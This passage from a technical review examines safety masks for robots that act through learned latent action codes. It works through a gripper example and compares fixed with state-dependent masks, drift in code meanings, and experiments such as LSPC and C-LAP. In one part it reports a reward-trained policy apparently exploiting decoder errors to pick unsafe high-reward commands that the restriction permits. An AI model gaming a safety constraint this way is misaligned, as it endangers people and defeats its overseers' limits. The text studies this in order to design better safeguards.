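If φ accepts exactly the commands in U(s), the mask accepts exactly the codes in Z(s). If φ also rejects some safe commands, as practical tests do, the mask rejects the codes that decode to them. To compute m, the robot needs the decoder, the current state and everything φ relies on, such as a model of the dynamics and the position of the glass. The designer of an exact mask must therefore still state the constraint in terms of commands.

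When the policy proposes an unsafe action, a filter alters the command, possibly to something the decoder would never produce. With a mask, the policy instead selects its next-ranked code, and the robot executes the decoder's output unaltered.

### The mask on the gripper

Code A halves the gripper's distance to the glass, moving at most 4 cm, so from x cm it takes the gripper to (10 + x)/2 or less. This is at most 9, and therefore safe, when x is at most 8. Code B takes the gripper to x + 3, which is safe when x is at most 6. Code C always retreats. Code D advances 2 cm from positions below 5 cm, which keeps the gripper short of 7 cm, and retreats from all other positions. C and D are therefore safe at every permitted position.

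| Gripper at | A leads to | B leads to | C leads to | D leads to | Safe codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4 | 3 | −2 | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 cm | 6.5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 6 cm | 8 | 9 | 4 | 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 7 cm | 8.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | A, C, D |
| 9 cm | 9.5 | 12 | 7 | 7 | C, D |

The intersection of the safe code sets is {C, D}, so a sound fixed mask has to ban both A and B. A gripper that starts at 0 can then use D to reach 2, 4 and 6 cm, but it never gets past 6 cm because both remaining codes send it back from there, although everything up to 9 cm is safe.

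A designer who looks at the codes one by one might ban only B, which is obviously unsafe, and keep A because its steps shrink near the glass. Repeating A from 0 leads to 4, 7 and 8.5 cm, but the fourth step ends at 9.25 cm, past the limit. This mistake is easy to miss in testing because A looks safe for the first three steps.

The state-dependent mask permits B at 0, 3 and 6 cm. Choosing B three times brings the gripper to exactly 9 cm, where the mask bans both A and B. But even an exact mask can only select among the commands that the codes decode to. A gripper that reaches 8.5 cm using A cannot move the last half centimeter, because no code decodes to +0.5 cm there. A projecting filter would instead shorten A's command.

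In some states no code is safe even though a safe command exists. Consider the gripper with momentum from the previous section, whose displacement can shrink by at most 1 cm per step. If it has just moved 3 cm to arrive at 5, only commands from +2 to about +2.33 let it stop in time. Codes A and B give +2.5 and +3, which are too large, and C and D both give −2, which the gripper can't execute at that speed. The mask therefore has to ensure that a safe code, not just a safe command, exists after every step, or the robot needs a fallback command that bypasses the decoder.

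### When the codebook is retrained or large

A fixed mask is a list of banned codes, and retraining can change what those codes mean. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) examines Moto, an open-source latent action model with a codebook of 128 entries. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed agreed on 4.1 percent of codes even after the best possible relabeling, compared with 3.9 percent for a random pairing. Changing the numerical precision also changed the codes. After 200 training steps from the same starting point on the same data, two versions with nearly the same reconstruction error agreed on only 46 percent of codes. A designer would have to rebuild the list after every training run. A state-dependent mask adapts automatically, provided it calls the current decoder.

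Computing that mask means testing every code in the current state, which is the usual procedure for discrete actions according to Krasowski and colleagues. If decoding and testing each code takes one millisecond, a robot that tests them one at a time needs 16 milliseconds for 16 codes and over a minute for UniVLA's 65,536 combinations. Hsu and Stone use sequences of 16 symbols from a codebook of 6,561, giving about 10⁶¹ possibilities. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) describes a codebook of only 256 entries, but its model uses one symbol for each command in a chunk of 8 to 25, so even the shortest chunks have about 10¹⁹ possible codes. A smaller codebook would mean fewer tests, but Hsu and Stone found that reducing theirs to 625 entries cut success on two test tasks from 83 to 47 percent.

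Masking single symbols within a sequence may not separate safe motions from unsafe ones, because the decoder may read the sequence as a whole, and the same symbol can then be part of both a gentle motion and a violent one. To guarantee safety, the mask would have to allow only symbols that are safe in every combination with the others. This is the intersection result again, with sequences in place of states.

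A better way is to test only the codes the policy proposes. The robot draws a code from the policy, decodes it, tests the resulting command, and draws again if the command fails. The accepted code follows the masked distribution π′ exactly, because rejection removes the unsafe codes and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. If the policy puts a total probability p on safe codes, the robot needs 1/p draws on average, which is 2 draws when p is 50 percent and 100 when p is 1 percent. It therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback if it reaches that limit. Policy-gradient training also needs p, because p is the denominator in the formula for π′. The robot can only estimate p from its rejections.

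Learning the mask by trial and error would avoid the test. Reboul and colleagues study this for problems where computing the mask takes most of the computation, such as construction design, where checking one change can require a long simulation. They assume that an action is valid when a weighted sum of d known features is positive, and that each attempt reveals the exact sum. An agent that avoids actions it can already infer are invalid then makes at most d mistakes. Nothing suggests that the safe codes of a neural decoder follow such a simple rule, and on a physical robot every mistake means executing an unsafe command.

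### Continuous codes

If a code is a short vector of real numbers, the mask has to describe a region instead of a list, and that region can be in separate pieces even when the safe commands form a single interval. Suppose the gripper had one continuous code z between −2 and 2, and a decoder that returns u = 4 − z². At 7 cm, commands up to +2 are safe, so z must be at most −1.41 or at least 1.41. The codes −2 and 2 both decode to 0, which keeps the gripper still, but their midpoint, 0, decodes to +4 and drives the gripper into the glass. A policy that averages safe codes from the two pieces, or moves smoothly from one piece to the other, can therefore output unsafe codes.

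Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask for continuous actions that rescales the whole range to fit inside the safe one. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same center. For the gripper's commands at 7 cm, the range from −4 to 4 shrinks to −2 to 2. A proposed +3 becomes +1.5, and the gripper can no longer make its faster retreats, although they are safe. No such box exists for the continuous code in the example, because its center would have to be 0, which is unsafe.

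Sampling from the policy and rejecting unsafe samples works for a safe region of any shape. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) applies this method to continuous actions whose permitted set depends on the state. The method becomes inefficient only when the policy puts very little probability on the safe region, because most samples are then rejected.

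### Random decoders

Some networks generate commands partly at random. Routray and colleagues describe one in ViPRA that starts each chunk of commands from random noise and refines it in ten steps. If a decoder works this way, the same code in the same state can produce a safe command one time and an unsafe one the next, so there is no fixed set of codes that decode to permitted commands.

A designer could require that a code be safe with, say, 99 percent probability. To establish that with 95 percent confidence by sampling, the robot would have to decode each code it might permit about 300 times without a failure. Drawing the noise first takes much less computation. With the noise fixed, the decoder is a deterministic function of state and code, so the robot can test the resulting command and then execute it. If the robot decoded again with new noise after the test, it could execute a command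 it had not tested.

Ascari and colleagues take a softer approach. They multiply each option's probability under the policy by its estimated probability of being safe, then rescale. An ordinary mask is the special case in which every estimate is 0 or 1. When the estimates fall between 0 and 1, risky options stay available. Suppose the policy is indifferent between two codes that are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After reweighting, it chooses the safer code 90 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of a violation from 50 to 18 percent. Banning the riskier code would lower it to 10 percent.

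### Codes that unfold into several commands

When a code stands for a chunk of commands, it is safe only if every command is permitted in the state where the robot will execute it. The test therefore has to predict the intermediate states, and prediction errors accumulate. Longer chunks are also safe in fewer places. Code B is safe up to 6 cm, but a code that meant "+3 twice" would be safe only up to 3 cm, and "+3 three times" only up to 0. At 4 cm, the mask would have to ban the double step even though the first step is harmless.

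Many robots execute only part of a chunk before choosing again. ViPRA predicts 14 commands at a time, and in its tests on physical robots, it executed seven before predicting again. In such a system, the mask needs to check only the commands that the robot will execute and whether the robot can continue safely from where they end.

Where no model can predict the intermediate states, a network can learn how safe a whole sequence is. Ascari and colleagues do this for options, which are behaviors that run for several steps until a stopping condition holds. In their town, each option means going to the next intersection in one of four directions. They define an option's safety as the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. Fourteen steps that are each 99 percent safe give a product of only 87 percent. A safety critic learns this quantity recursively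 from experience. At each state, it estimates the safety of the rest of the option as the safety of the present step, multiplied by the safety of the rest from the next state if the option continues.

On the map where the agent sometimes keeps sliding in its previous direction, using a pretrained critic led to 98 percent fewer violations during training than using a shield that checked each step separately. Using a critic that learned alongside the policy led to 75 percent fewer violations than the shield. But the shield checked only one cell ahead, so it could not account for slides. A command filter that checks for a safe continuation would have accounted for them, so the result is mostly evidence for checking further ahead. It does not show that it is better to constrain options than single steps.

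### When there is no decoder

A latent action model trained only on video has codes and a forward model, but nothing that turns codes into commands. The command-level test has nothing to test, and Z(s) is undefined. The designer can still ask what the forward model predicts and keep the codes whose predicted image passes an inspection:

Z′(o) = { z : F(o, z) passes the image test },

where o is the current camera image and the test might be a classifier that detects a toppled glass.

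There is some evidence that forward models can be used to answer such questions. Routray and colleagues extracted codes from a video of an upward motion and applied them to the first frame of a video of a downward motion. The predicted frames showed upward motion in the new scene. They also suggest planning by generating predicted videos for various codes and having another model score them. But their demonstration only covers the direction of motion, and safety usually depends on finer details. If an image 256 pixels wide covers one meter of table, each pixel covers about 4 mm, so a gripper at 8.9 cm looks almost the same as one at 9.1 cm.

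Some harms do not appear in the predicted frame, such as excessive force, contact behind another object, or a collision that happens between the current and predicted frames and leaves no visible change. A forward model trained on few examples of breaking glass may also predict that a glass stays intact, and the mask would then permit the code that breaks it. If a decoder is added later, its command may not produce the predicted motion, so a code that passed inspection would still need its command tested.

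## Does the same code have the same effect in different states?

A fixed mask is sound only if every code it keeps is safe in every state the robot can reach. Whether such a mask can permit anything useful depends on how much a code's effect varies between states, and some of that variation is intentional.

### Why useful codes change their meaning

In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), Losey, Jeon and colleagues let people steer a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. The joystick position is the code, and a decoder turns it into motion of all seven joints. Two numbers cannot specify seven joint motions, so the decoder has to fill in the rest from the state. When the arm is far from a plate of tofu, pushing the joystick right might move the fork toward the plate. Once the fork is there, the same push might turn it for cutting. Losey and colleagues conclude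 that codes have to mean different things in different contexts.

However, a user who holds the joystick to the right doesn't expect the arm to reverse halfway. They therefore also require consistency, meaning that a code should act similarly in nearby states. Let T(s, u) be the state that follows when the robot executes command u in state s. A set of codes is consistent if, for every code z,

d( T(s₁, D(s₁, z)), T(s₂, D(s₂, z)) ) < ε whenever s₁ and s₂ are less than δ apart.

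Here d is a distance that suits the task, such as the difference in hand position or in the tilt of a cup. The definition requires only that some positive ε and δ exist. Any arm with limited reach meets this requirement if ε is large enough, so the requirement is meaningful only once someone sets a maximum ε. The definition also doesn't limit how much the code's effects can differ between distant states.

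In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) tested consistency on a simulated arm with five joints. They picked 25 states along a task, applied the same grid of codes between −1 and 1 in each, and recorded how far and in which direction the hand moved. They then fitted one straight line from code to movement for all 25 states, which would fit badly if a code did something different in each state. When the task was to trace a wave, the line explained 94 to 95 percent of the variation for decoders that used the state. It explained 99 percent for a linear method that ignored the state, but the state-dependent decoders had only 1 to 4 percent of that method's error in reproducing the demonstrated commands. In this small setting, using the state made the decoders slightly less consistent but much more accurate.

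A code can be safe without being consistent. Code D is inconsistent at 5 cm, because it takes the gripper from 4.9 to 6.9 cm but from 5 to 3 cm, yet it is safe everywhere. Code A is consistent, since starting positions 0.1 cm apart lead to positions at most 0.1 cm apart, but it becomes unsafe beyond 8 cm. Consistency lets a designer extend a safety check to nearby positions. If A takes the gripper to 8.9 cm or less from some position, it is also safe from every position within 0.1 cm of that one. A designer could cover a whole region with a finite number of such checks, but only if they know how quickly the code's effect can change between positions.

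### Training leaves the labels free

Nearby states are the easy case. A robot may also have to work under a different camera, in different lighting or in another room, and the training described so far does not require a code to keep its meaning there. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose the training videos come from several contexts. For each context c, choose any relabeling G_c, a one-to-one mapping of the codes onto themselves. Now change the inverse model so that it outputs relabeled codes, and change the forward model so that it undoes the relabeling before it predicts:

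I′(o, o′) = G_c( I(o, o′) )

F′(o, z) = F( o, G_c⁻¹(z) )

The new pair predicts

F′( o, I′(o, o′) ) = F( o, G_c⁻¹( G_c( I(o, o′) ) ) ) = F( o, I(o, o′) ),

which is exactly what the old pair predicted. Every predicted frame is the same, and so is the training loss. In kitchen videos, code 1 could stand for "forward" and code 2 for "back", while in garage videos it is the other way round. Because the model only ever uses a code from a clip to predict frames in that same clip, the swap costs nothing. It becomes visible only when someone takes a code from a kitchen clip and applies it in the garage.

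The proof assumes that the networks can recognize the context from the image and are flexible enough to represent a separate relabeling for each one. In practice, a single network handles all contexts, and it may well learn one meaning of "forward" more easily than several. The proof therefore shows that the loss allows drift, but experiments are needed to show whether drift occurs. Additional training terms can also limit the possible relabelings. Many models with continuous codes penalize deviation from a standard bell-shaped distribution, and Jiang and colleagues show that in general this leaves only reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign, although a change of sign is enough to swap left and right.

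The same argument applies to a robot. If the decoder's training data include recorded commands from every context, the decoder can undo the relabeling just as the forward model does, and a policy trained on the relabeled codes will learn to output them. The robot then executes the same commands as before, so tests of task success cannot detect that the labels differ between contexts. But a list of banned codes depends on those labels, so banning one code can block different commands in different contexts.

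### Reading the action from the code

To look for drift, Jiang and colleagues used recordings from a game engine with eight known actions, four for moving and four for turning the camera. Some recordings are first-person, and others show the character from behind in different surroundings. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the action from the code, on one view and tested it on both. The scores are macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the eight actions so that rare actions count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. AdaWorld is an earlier latent action model without Olaf-World's extra training objective.

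| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | First-person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third-person | First-person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

AdaWorld's score drops from 0.60 to 0.48 when a probe trained on first-person video is tested on third-person video. A probe trained on third-person video also scores only 0.48 there, so the whole drop could come from AdaWorld's codes containing less information about the action in third-person video, without any drift in what each code represents. It is fairer to compare two probes tested on the same view, one trained on that view and one on the other. By that measure, AdaWorld loses nothing in one direction and 0.10 in the other, while Olaf-World loses 0.20 and 0.22. Olaf-World's codes are more informative in all four rows, but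 a good part of the extra information can be read only by a probe trained on the same view.

Olaf-World adds an objective that gives the codes a common reference. A frozen video network, pretrained on other video, computes features for each frame, and the average change in these features over a short clip describes the effect. Training rewards the model when the clip's average code, passed through a small network, points in the same direction as that change. If walking forward changes the features similarly in the kitchen and the garage, swapping the labels now raises the loss. The quality of this reference depends on the features. For example, turning the camera left or right remained hard to match between views, because the same control moves the picture differently when the camera is behind the character.

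The choice of video network also matters, and results in one context may not show which network will do better in another. In a shorter training run, probes on one network scored 0.70 on first-person video and probes on another scored 0.66. On third-person video, the same probes scored 0.30 and 0.47, reversing the order.

A probe's success shows that the code contains the information and that one linear rule extracts it in both contexts, but not that the forward model or the decoder uses the code in the same way. The probe also covers only codes that the inverse model produced from real transitions, while a mask must work on codes that the policy might choose in states where nobody has recorded them. Kim (2026) similarly points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that, for models trained on passive video, predicting what happened does not determine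 what a different action would have caused without further assumptions or interventions. Finally, 0.81 is an average over ordinary actions, but a ban may depend on one rare motion.

### What else gets into a code

A code can keep its relation to the action and still change with the scene, because it records other things as well. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyze this in a simplified model that is small enough to solve exactly. The later observation is

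o′ = o + q + e,

where q is the change caused by the action and e is any other change, such as somebody walking past. The inverse and forward models are linear. If q and e are uncorrelated with o, training amounts to principal component analysis of q + e, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Nothing in the loss distinguishes q from e. Suppose the code is a single number, the gripper's motion changes one image feature with variance 1, and a swaying curtain changes another with variance 4. Recording the curtain leaves an error of 1, while recording the gripper leaves an error of 4, so the best code describes the curtain.

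The same analysis also shows that the code may contain part of the current observation, as long as the forward model subtracts it. For the gripper, the inverse model could output z = q + x/2 instead of the displacement q, and the forward model could predict x/2 + z. The prediction is still correct, x + q, but a code z now stands for the displacement z − x/2. Code 4 means +4 cm at position 0 cm, +2 cm at 4 cm and +0.5 cm at 7 cm. This is Olaf-World's relabeling, but with a different relabeling at each position. Zhang and colleagues found that altering the images during training reduces the problem, and that also training the model to predict known actions steers the code toward q. Their analysis covers continuous codes and linear networks, so it explains how irrelevant content can enter a code but not how much of it a large model will pick up.

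Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, measured how much the background affects latent action codes. Using simulated bodies that walk or hop in front of unrelated video, they froze either the body's motion or the background's. The background accounted for 76 percent of the codes' combined response to these two changes in LAPO, an early model that predicts pixels, 40 percent in LAOM, which predicts learned features, and 9 percent in their own Agent-State LAM. Their model compresses each frame into a short description, which is trained to distinguish that frame from its neighbors in the video. The pose of a moving leg helps with this, but a wall doesn't because it looks the same in neighboring frames. Replacing a motionless background still changed this model's codes somewhat (0.14 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.28 for LAOM).

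Xie and colleagues also added Olaf-World's alignment objective to LAOM. The background's share rose from 40 to 44 percent, and the model's success rate at finding the frame with the most similar pose against a new background fell from 40 to 37 percent. The background video filled most of the picture, so the features that were supposed to describe the effect mostly described the background. On six sets of real robot recordings, where the robot causes more of the visible change, the same objective made hand movements easier to read from UniVLA's continuous codes in every set. It helped less with the discrete symbols, which UniVLA's policy uses and a mask would list. The error fell in only four of the six sets, and in two of those by just 0.01.

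### Reusing a code in another scene

A more direct test is to take a code from one scene and apply it in another. Ding, Shah and Tian (2026) did this in *TERRA* with 29 sources of robot recordings. They extracted a code from a donor clip and gave it to the forward model with the first frame of a different recording from the same source. The forward model predicted how the image features would change, and a linear reader, fitted only to real clips, translated this change into a robot action. They then compared that action with the one in the donor clip, using an error scale on which always guessing the average action scores 1.

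A code's effect drifts as the starting frame becomes less similar to the donor's, and training can reduce this drift without removing it. With ordinary training, the error was 0.267 higher for the least similar quarter of starting frames than for the most similar quarter. TERRA adds a training step that applies codes in other scenes and penalizes changes in the direction of the effect, which reduced the gap to 0.087. Over the less similar half of starting frames, this step lowered the error for 22 of the 29 sources, but for one source, RoboTurk, it raised the error from 0.82 to 1.22, which is worse than guessing the average. TERRA also deliberately lets the size of the effect vary, which is a problem for a ban. With the gripper at 7 cm, for example, +2 and +3 have the same direction, but only +2 is safe.

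Low drift can also mean that the model's predictions barely depend on the code. In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) grouped game transitions by their true action, moved each code to the other scenes in its group, and compared the prediction error there with the error in the code's own scene. Their leakage score is near 0 if the code works equally well in both and 1 if it simply stores the future frame. In the game Crafter, AdaWorld scored 0.01, which looks almost perfect, but its predictions hardly depended on the code, so moving the code made little difference to the error. CLAW scored 0.28, and its predictions depended strongly on the code. It trains the inverse model to make prediction from the code alone fail, which discourages the code from storing the future frame. Its leakage still varied widely between games, from 0.17 in Ninja to 0.51 in Climber.

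Two papers give evidence that a code can have a similar effect in a different scene. Ayalew and colleagues applied codes from one robot video to the first frame of another, and within four steps the predicted gripper closely followed the original motion. The objects moved differently because they were in different places. In *FlexLAM*, Yoshimoto, Hu and colleagues (2026) transferred codes between human hands and robot grippers, and the predicted frames reproduced the original movements. They then extracted a new code from the predicted motion, applied it in the original scene and recovered the original result.

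However, the return trip adds little evidence that a code has the same effect in different scenes. Suppose a code means "forward" in one scene and "back" in another. The forward model would predict a backward motion in the second scene, the inverse model would correctly label that motion with the same code, and the code would mean "forward" again back in the first scene. Any inverse and forward model that agree with each other within each scene would pass this test. The evidence comes instead from the frames in the middle, where a viewer can see whether the hand moved the right way, but those are selected examples without error rates.

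Ayalew and colleagues note that when a Crafter player walks into an obstacle, almost nothing changes on screen, even though the player is pressing a movement key. A model that learns from images may therefore give "push against the wall" nearly the same code as "stay still". On a robot, the two actions differ in contact force, which matters for safety. Jiang and colleagues report that when a transferred motion would have caused a collision in the new scene, their video generator sometimes altered or removed the obstacle. A mask that relied on such a prediction would permit the code because the predicted path is clear.

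### Doesn't the effect of a command vary too?

The effect of a command also depends on the state. A displacement of +3 cm is harmless when it starts at 2 cm but breaks the glass when it starts at 7 cm, so a fixed ban on commands would have the same defect as a fixed ban on codes. One could conclude that codes are no worse than commands, just less familiar.

In the definition of consistency, the effect of a code z in state s is T(s, D(s, z)), where T is the physics and D is the learned decoder, and both depend on the state. A rule about commands only has to account for T. In Losey and colleagues' simulation, T computes the next joint angle as the current angle plus velocity times the time step. Engineers can write such equations for a real arm, and a command filter combines them with measured joint angles and a margin for error. A rule about codes must also account for D, and no comparable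 equation predicts how a decoder's output changes when, for example, someone switches on a lamp.

Retraining makes the difference between latent codes and real controls larger. It can reassign the codes completely, as happened with Moto's codebook, even though the arm hasn't changed. A new gripper or a worn gear does change the physics, but engineers can measure the change and update the model.

Contact, slipping and the unknown weight of an unopened carton can all make a model of the dynamics wrong about what a command will do. Codes have the same problem, because they act on the world only through commands. The decoder is easier to predict than physics in one respect, since it is a program and the robot can compute its output for any given camera image and code before moving. But a fixed ban on a code requires knowing the decoder's output for every image the robot might receive in the future,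 and nobody has a list of those outputs.

A decoder can make a code's effect more consistent across states than a fixed command's effect. For example, a code that means "go to 8 cm" decodes to +3 from 5 cm and to +1 from 7 cm. The command changes with the state, but the effect stays the same, and the code is safe from both positions. Dependence on the state is therefore a problem only when nobody has specified or checked what the decoder does with the state. Some researchers train decoders specifically so that fixed limits on codes work.

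### A ban carried into another context

Suppose a designer works out the gripper's mask under ceiling lights and stores it as a table. Under a desk lamp, the camera image looks different and B and C swap effects, so B now decodes to −2 and C to +3. The policy trained in both kinds of light, so it chooses C where it would have chosen B under ceiling lights, and without a mask the robot moves exactly as before.

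At 7 cm, the table bans B and permits A, C and D. Under the desk lamp, this blocks a harmless retreat and lets the policy choose C, which drives the gripper into the glass. The more cautious mask, which permits only C and D at every position, fails in the same way. Listing the safe codes separately for each position does not help, because the lists still don't change with the lighting.

Actual drift is more likely to be partial, so a ban keeps working most of the time, but repeated attempts can still defeat it. If a ban stops 95 percent of attempts at a dangerous motion, and failures are independent, a policy that attempts the motion 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The failures may not stay independent, because if the motion earns a reward and training continues, the policy will shift toward the codes that the ban misses.

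None of these experiments carried a ban from one context to another. In the closest test, Yoshimoto and colleagues trained a decoder to translate codes into game actions using labels from a single task, then used it on eleven others. With ordinary codes of 64 symbols, the agent did worse than random play on one of the new tasks. FlexLAM avoided that failure and did better than the ordinary codes on most tasks. Its training randomly removes the end of the code, which pushes the most useful information into the first symbols. The ordinary codes may have failed because their meanings changed between tasks, but the labeled task also offered poor examples of play, which could have contributed. A ban that relied on the same mistranslation would permit the wrong motion, which is more serious than losing a few points in a game.

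A mask that the robot recomputes with its current decoder adapts to a change of context just as it adapts to retraining. If D′ is the decoder after relabeling, the command-level test gives

φ( s, D′(s, G_c(z)) ) = φ( s, D(s, z) ),

so the mask bans the same motions whatever their labels. Under the desk lamp it would decode C, find +3 and ban it at 7 cm. The designer never has to know that the labels changed, provided the test receives the gripper's true position.

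## How have restrictions on learned codes worked in experiments?

Several research groups avoid mismatches like the one under the desk lamp by training the decoder and the restriction to fit each other. A simple limit on codes can then work reasonably well. One robot used no limit because its designers had trained the decoder to avoid dangerous motions. But all of these decoders learned from recorded or simulated commands, and none from video alone.

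### A decoder that favors low-cost commands

Koirala and colleagues start from a fixed set of recordings with a state, a command, a reward and a cost at each step. Their method, Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC), first estimates Q(s, u), the total future cost to expect after command u in state s, and V(s), a typical total from that state. It then trains an encoder that turns each state and command into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs the command from the code and the state. Training also pulls the codes toward a standard bell curve centered on zero.

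The decoder becomes cautious because each recorded command counts in training with the weight

w(s, u) = exp( 2 · (V(s) − Q(s, u)) ).

A command whose expected cost is 1 below the typical value gets a weight of about 7.4, and one whose expected cost is 1 above it gets 0.14, so training the decoder weights the lower-cost command about 55 times as heavily. Codes near zero should then stand for commands that were common in the recordings and low in cost.

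LSPC next confines each of the 32 numbers to the range from −ε to ε, where ε is usually 0.25. These ranges form a box that is the same in every state, so it is a fixed mask for continuous codes. One version of the policy, LSPC-S, picks codes at random inside the box. The other, LSPC-O, trains a network to pick the codes inside the box that earn the most reward, while the decoder stays frozen.

Limiting all 32 numbers in the code to within 0.25 of zero makes the box very tight. If codes followed the bell curve exactly, a single number would fall in that range about 20 percent of the time, but all 32 would do so only about 3 times in 10²³. The policy can probably do little more than adjust the decoder's default command for the current state.

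A fixed mask is usually restrictive because it has to suit every state, but here the decoder does much of the adapting. Suppose the gripper's decoder had learned to return (9 − x)/2 + z, up to a maximum of 4 cm, so that code 0 normally covers half the remaining distance to the limit. Every code in the box is then safe as long as x is at most 9 − 2ε, which is 8.5 cm with ε = 0.25 but only 5 cm with ε = 2. For every code in the box to be safe all the way to 9 cm, the effect of z would also have to shrink as the gripper approaches the limit.

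Koirala and colleagues tested both versions on 28 simulated tasks from three benchmark suites. They divided the total cost of an episode by the permitted total, so a cost below 1 counts as safe. They scaled rewards so that 0 is the lowest return observed for the task and 1 is the highest. The table also includes two earlier methods that learn from the same recordings without restricting codes. FISOR builds hard safety constraints into training, and CDT is a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs.

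| Suite (reward / cost) | LSPC-S | LSPC-O | FISOR | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, 9 driving tasks | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| Safety Gymnasium, 11 tasks | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.85 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 1.04 |

LSPC-O stayed under the limit on all 28 tasks. FISOR did too, with lower average cost but also lower average reward. CDT went over the limit on ten tasks. LSPC-O's low costs mean little on two tasks that involve driving a small car to buttons, because its reward there was slightly below zero.

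LSPC-S, the supposedly conservative version, exceeded the limit on one task, a walking task called Walker2dVel. Its cost was 1.28 and its reward 0.56, while LSPC-O, with a box of the same size, had a cost of 0.02 and a reward of 0.76. The box must therefore contain codes that break the rule, and LSPC-O did better because it chose different codes from the same box. Any cost above zero in the two LSPC columns came from a code inside the box. Koirala and colleagues have shown that violations can stay within a budget, which is a weaker property than soundness.

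### How much of the safety comes from the box?

The decoder appears to matter more than the box, because keeping the policy's codes near zero achieves little if the decoder hasn't learned to turn those codes into safe commands. In an experiment on a running robot with a speed limit, Koirala and colleagues swapped the roles of the decoder and the second network. They trained the decoder to favor high reward and the second network to find codes within the box that reduced speeding. A tight box made this difficult. A looser box reduced speeding somewhat, but also lowered the reward.

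The size of the box still determines how far the policy can steer the decoder away from safe commands. On one driving task, widening the box raised both the reward and the cost of LSPC-O. The developers suggest that the network trained to maximize reward exploits decoder errors by choosing codes that produce high-reward but unsafe commands. Random codes rarely trigger such errors, which may be why LSPC-S remained safe in several experiments where weaker cost weighting raised LSPC-O's cost. Testing a restriction only on random codes can therefore miss unsafe commands that a trained policy may find.

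The method has no rule for choosing a box size that meets a given cost limit. Koirala and colleagues used 0.25 for most tasks but relaxed it to 0.6 for LSPC-O on seven of the eight Bullet tasks to earn more reward. They describe the missing link between box size and cost as a key limitation. Meeting a stricter limit would require trying smaller boxes and measuring the resulting cost.

They do prove a bound on how far the expected total cost can exceed the permitted total κ:

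expected cost − κ ≤ 2C/(1 − γ)² · ( √(d₁/2) + √(d₂/2) ).

Here C is the largest possible cost of one step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count less. The other two quantities are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The first, d₁, compares the trained policy with the safe policy that the decoder defines, and d₂ compares that safe policy with the best policy that stays within the limit. The proof assumes that both are small, but nobody has measured d₂ because the best policy is unknown.

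Realistic numbers make the bound very loose. Koirala and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so with C = 1 the factor in front is 20,000. If both divergences were 0.01, a very close match, the permitted excess would be about 2,800. But the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even for a robot that violates the constraint at every step. The bound is tighter than this maximum only when both divergences are below roughly 0.00001. Under a further theorem, the excess shrinks to zero as the number of recordings grows, but the proof assumes that the trained policy matches the best one on the recorded states.

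Even a tight bound of this kind would apply only to an average. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that constraints on expected cost cannot certify that an individual action is safe.

### Familiar codes and safe codes

A restriction that looks almost the same can have a purpose unrelated to safety. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) addresses a general problem of learning from recordings. A policy that cannot try things out tends to drift toward commands that the recordings don't cover, because its value estimates for them are often far too high and no experience corrects those estimates.

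Their system, C-LAP, learns a mean μ(s) and a spread σ(s) for the codes that reproduce the recorded commands in each state. The policy outputs a number v between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the code, and the system converts it into

z = μ(s) + v · k · σ(s).

C-LAP confines the policy to a box that extends k spreads to either side of the mean. Unlike LSPC's box, this one moves and changes size with the state. On recordings of a simulated walking robot, values of k between 0.5 and 3 mostly made little difference, but training collapsed at k = 10. Without any limit, returns also collapsed, and value estimates rose far above the actual returns. On a benchmark with camera images, C-LAP raised the best average score from 31.5 to 58.8.

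These results show that limiting codes can reliably keep a policy close to its training data. Whether that makes the robot safe depends on the data. When the recordings came from an expert, even an untrained policy scored well, because nearly every code in the box decoded to something an expert might do. A robot trained on a careless operator's recordings would likewise act carelessly. If half of the commands recorded with the gripper at 7 cm were +3, C-LAP's box would include +3 there. LSPC's cost weights are meant to exclude such commands.

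### Learning from unsafe examples

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) found that training a decoder only on recordings of safe behavior can backfire, leading it to produce unsafe commands. Such training includes no unsafe commands from which the decoder could learn to assign them low probability, and generative networks are known to assign high probability to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

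Their decoder therefore learns from both kinds of example. It takes a code, the current camera image and a safety variable c, which another network infers from the last 16 images. The variable can carry information that the current image lacks, such as the position of an object that the arm now hides. Apart from a term that keeps c close to a standard distribution, training maximizes

log p(u | s, c) − k · log p(u⁻ | s, c),

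where u is a safe recorded command, u⁻ an unsafe one and k a small weight. The first term makes safe commands more likely under the decoder and the second makes unsafe ones less likely.

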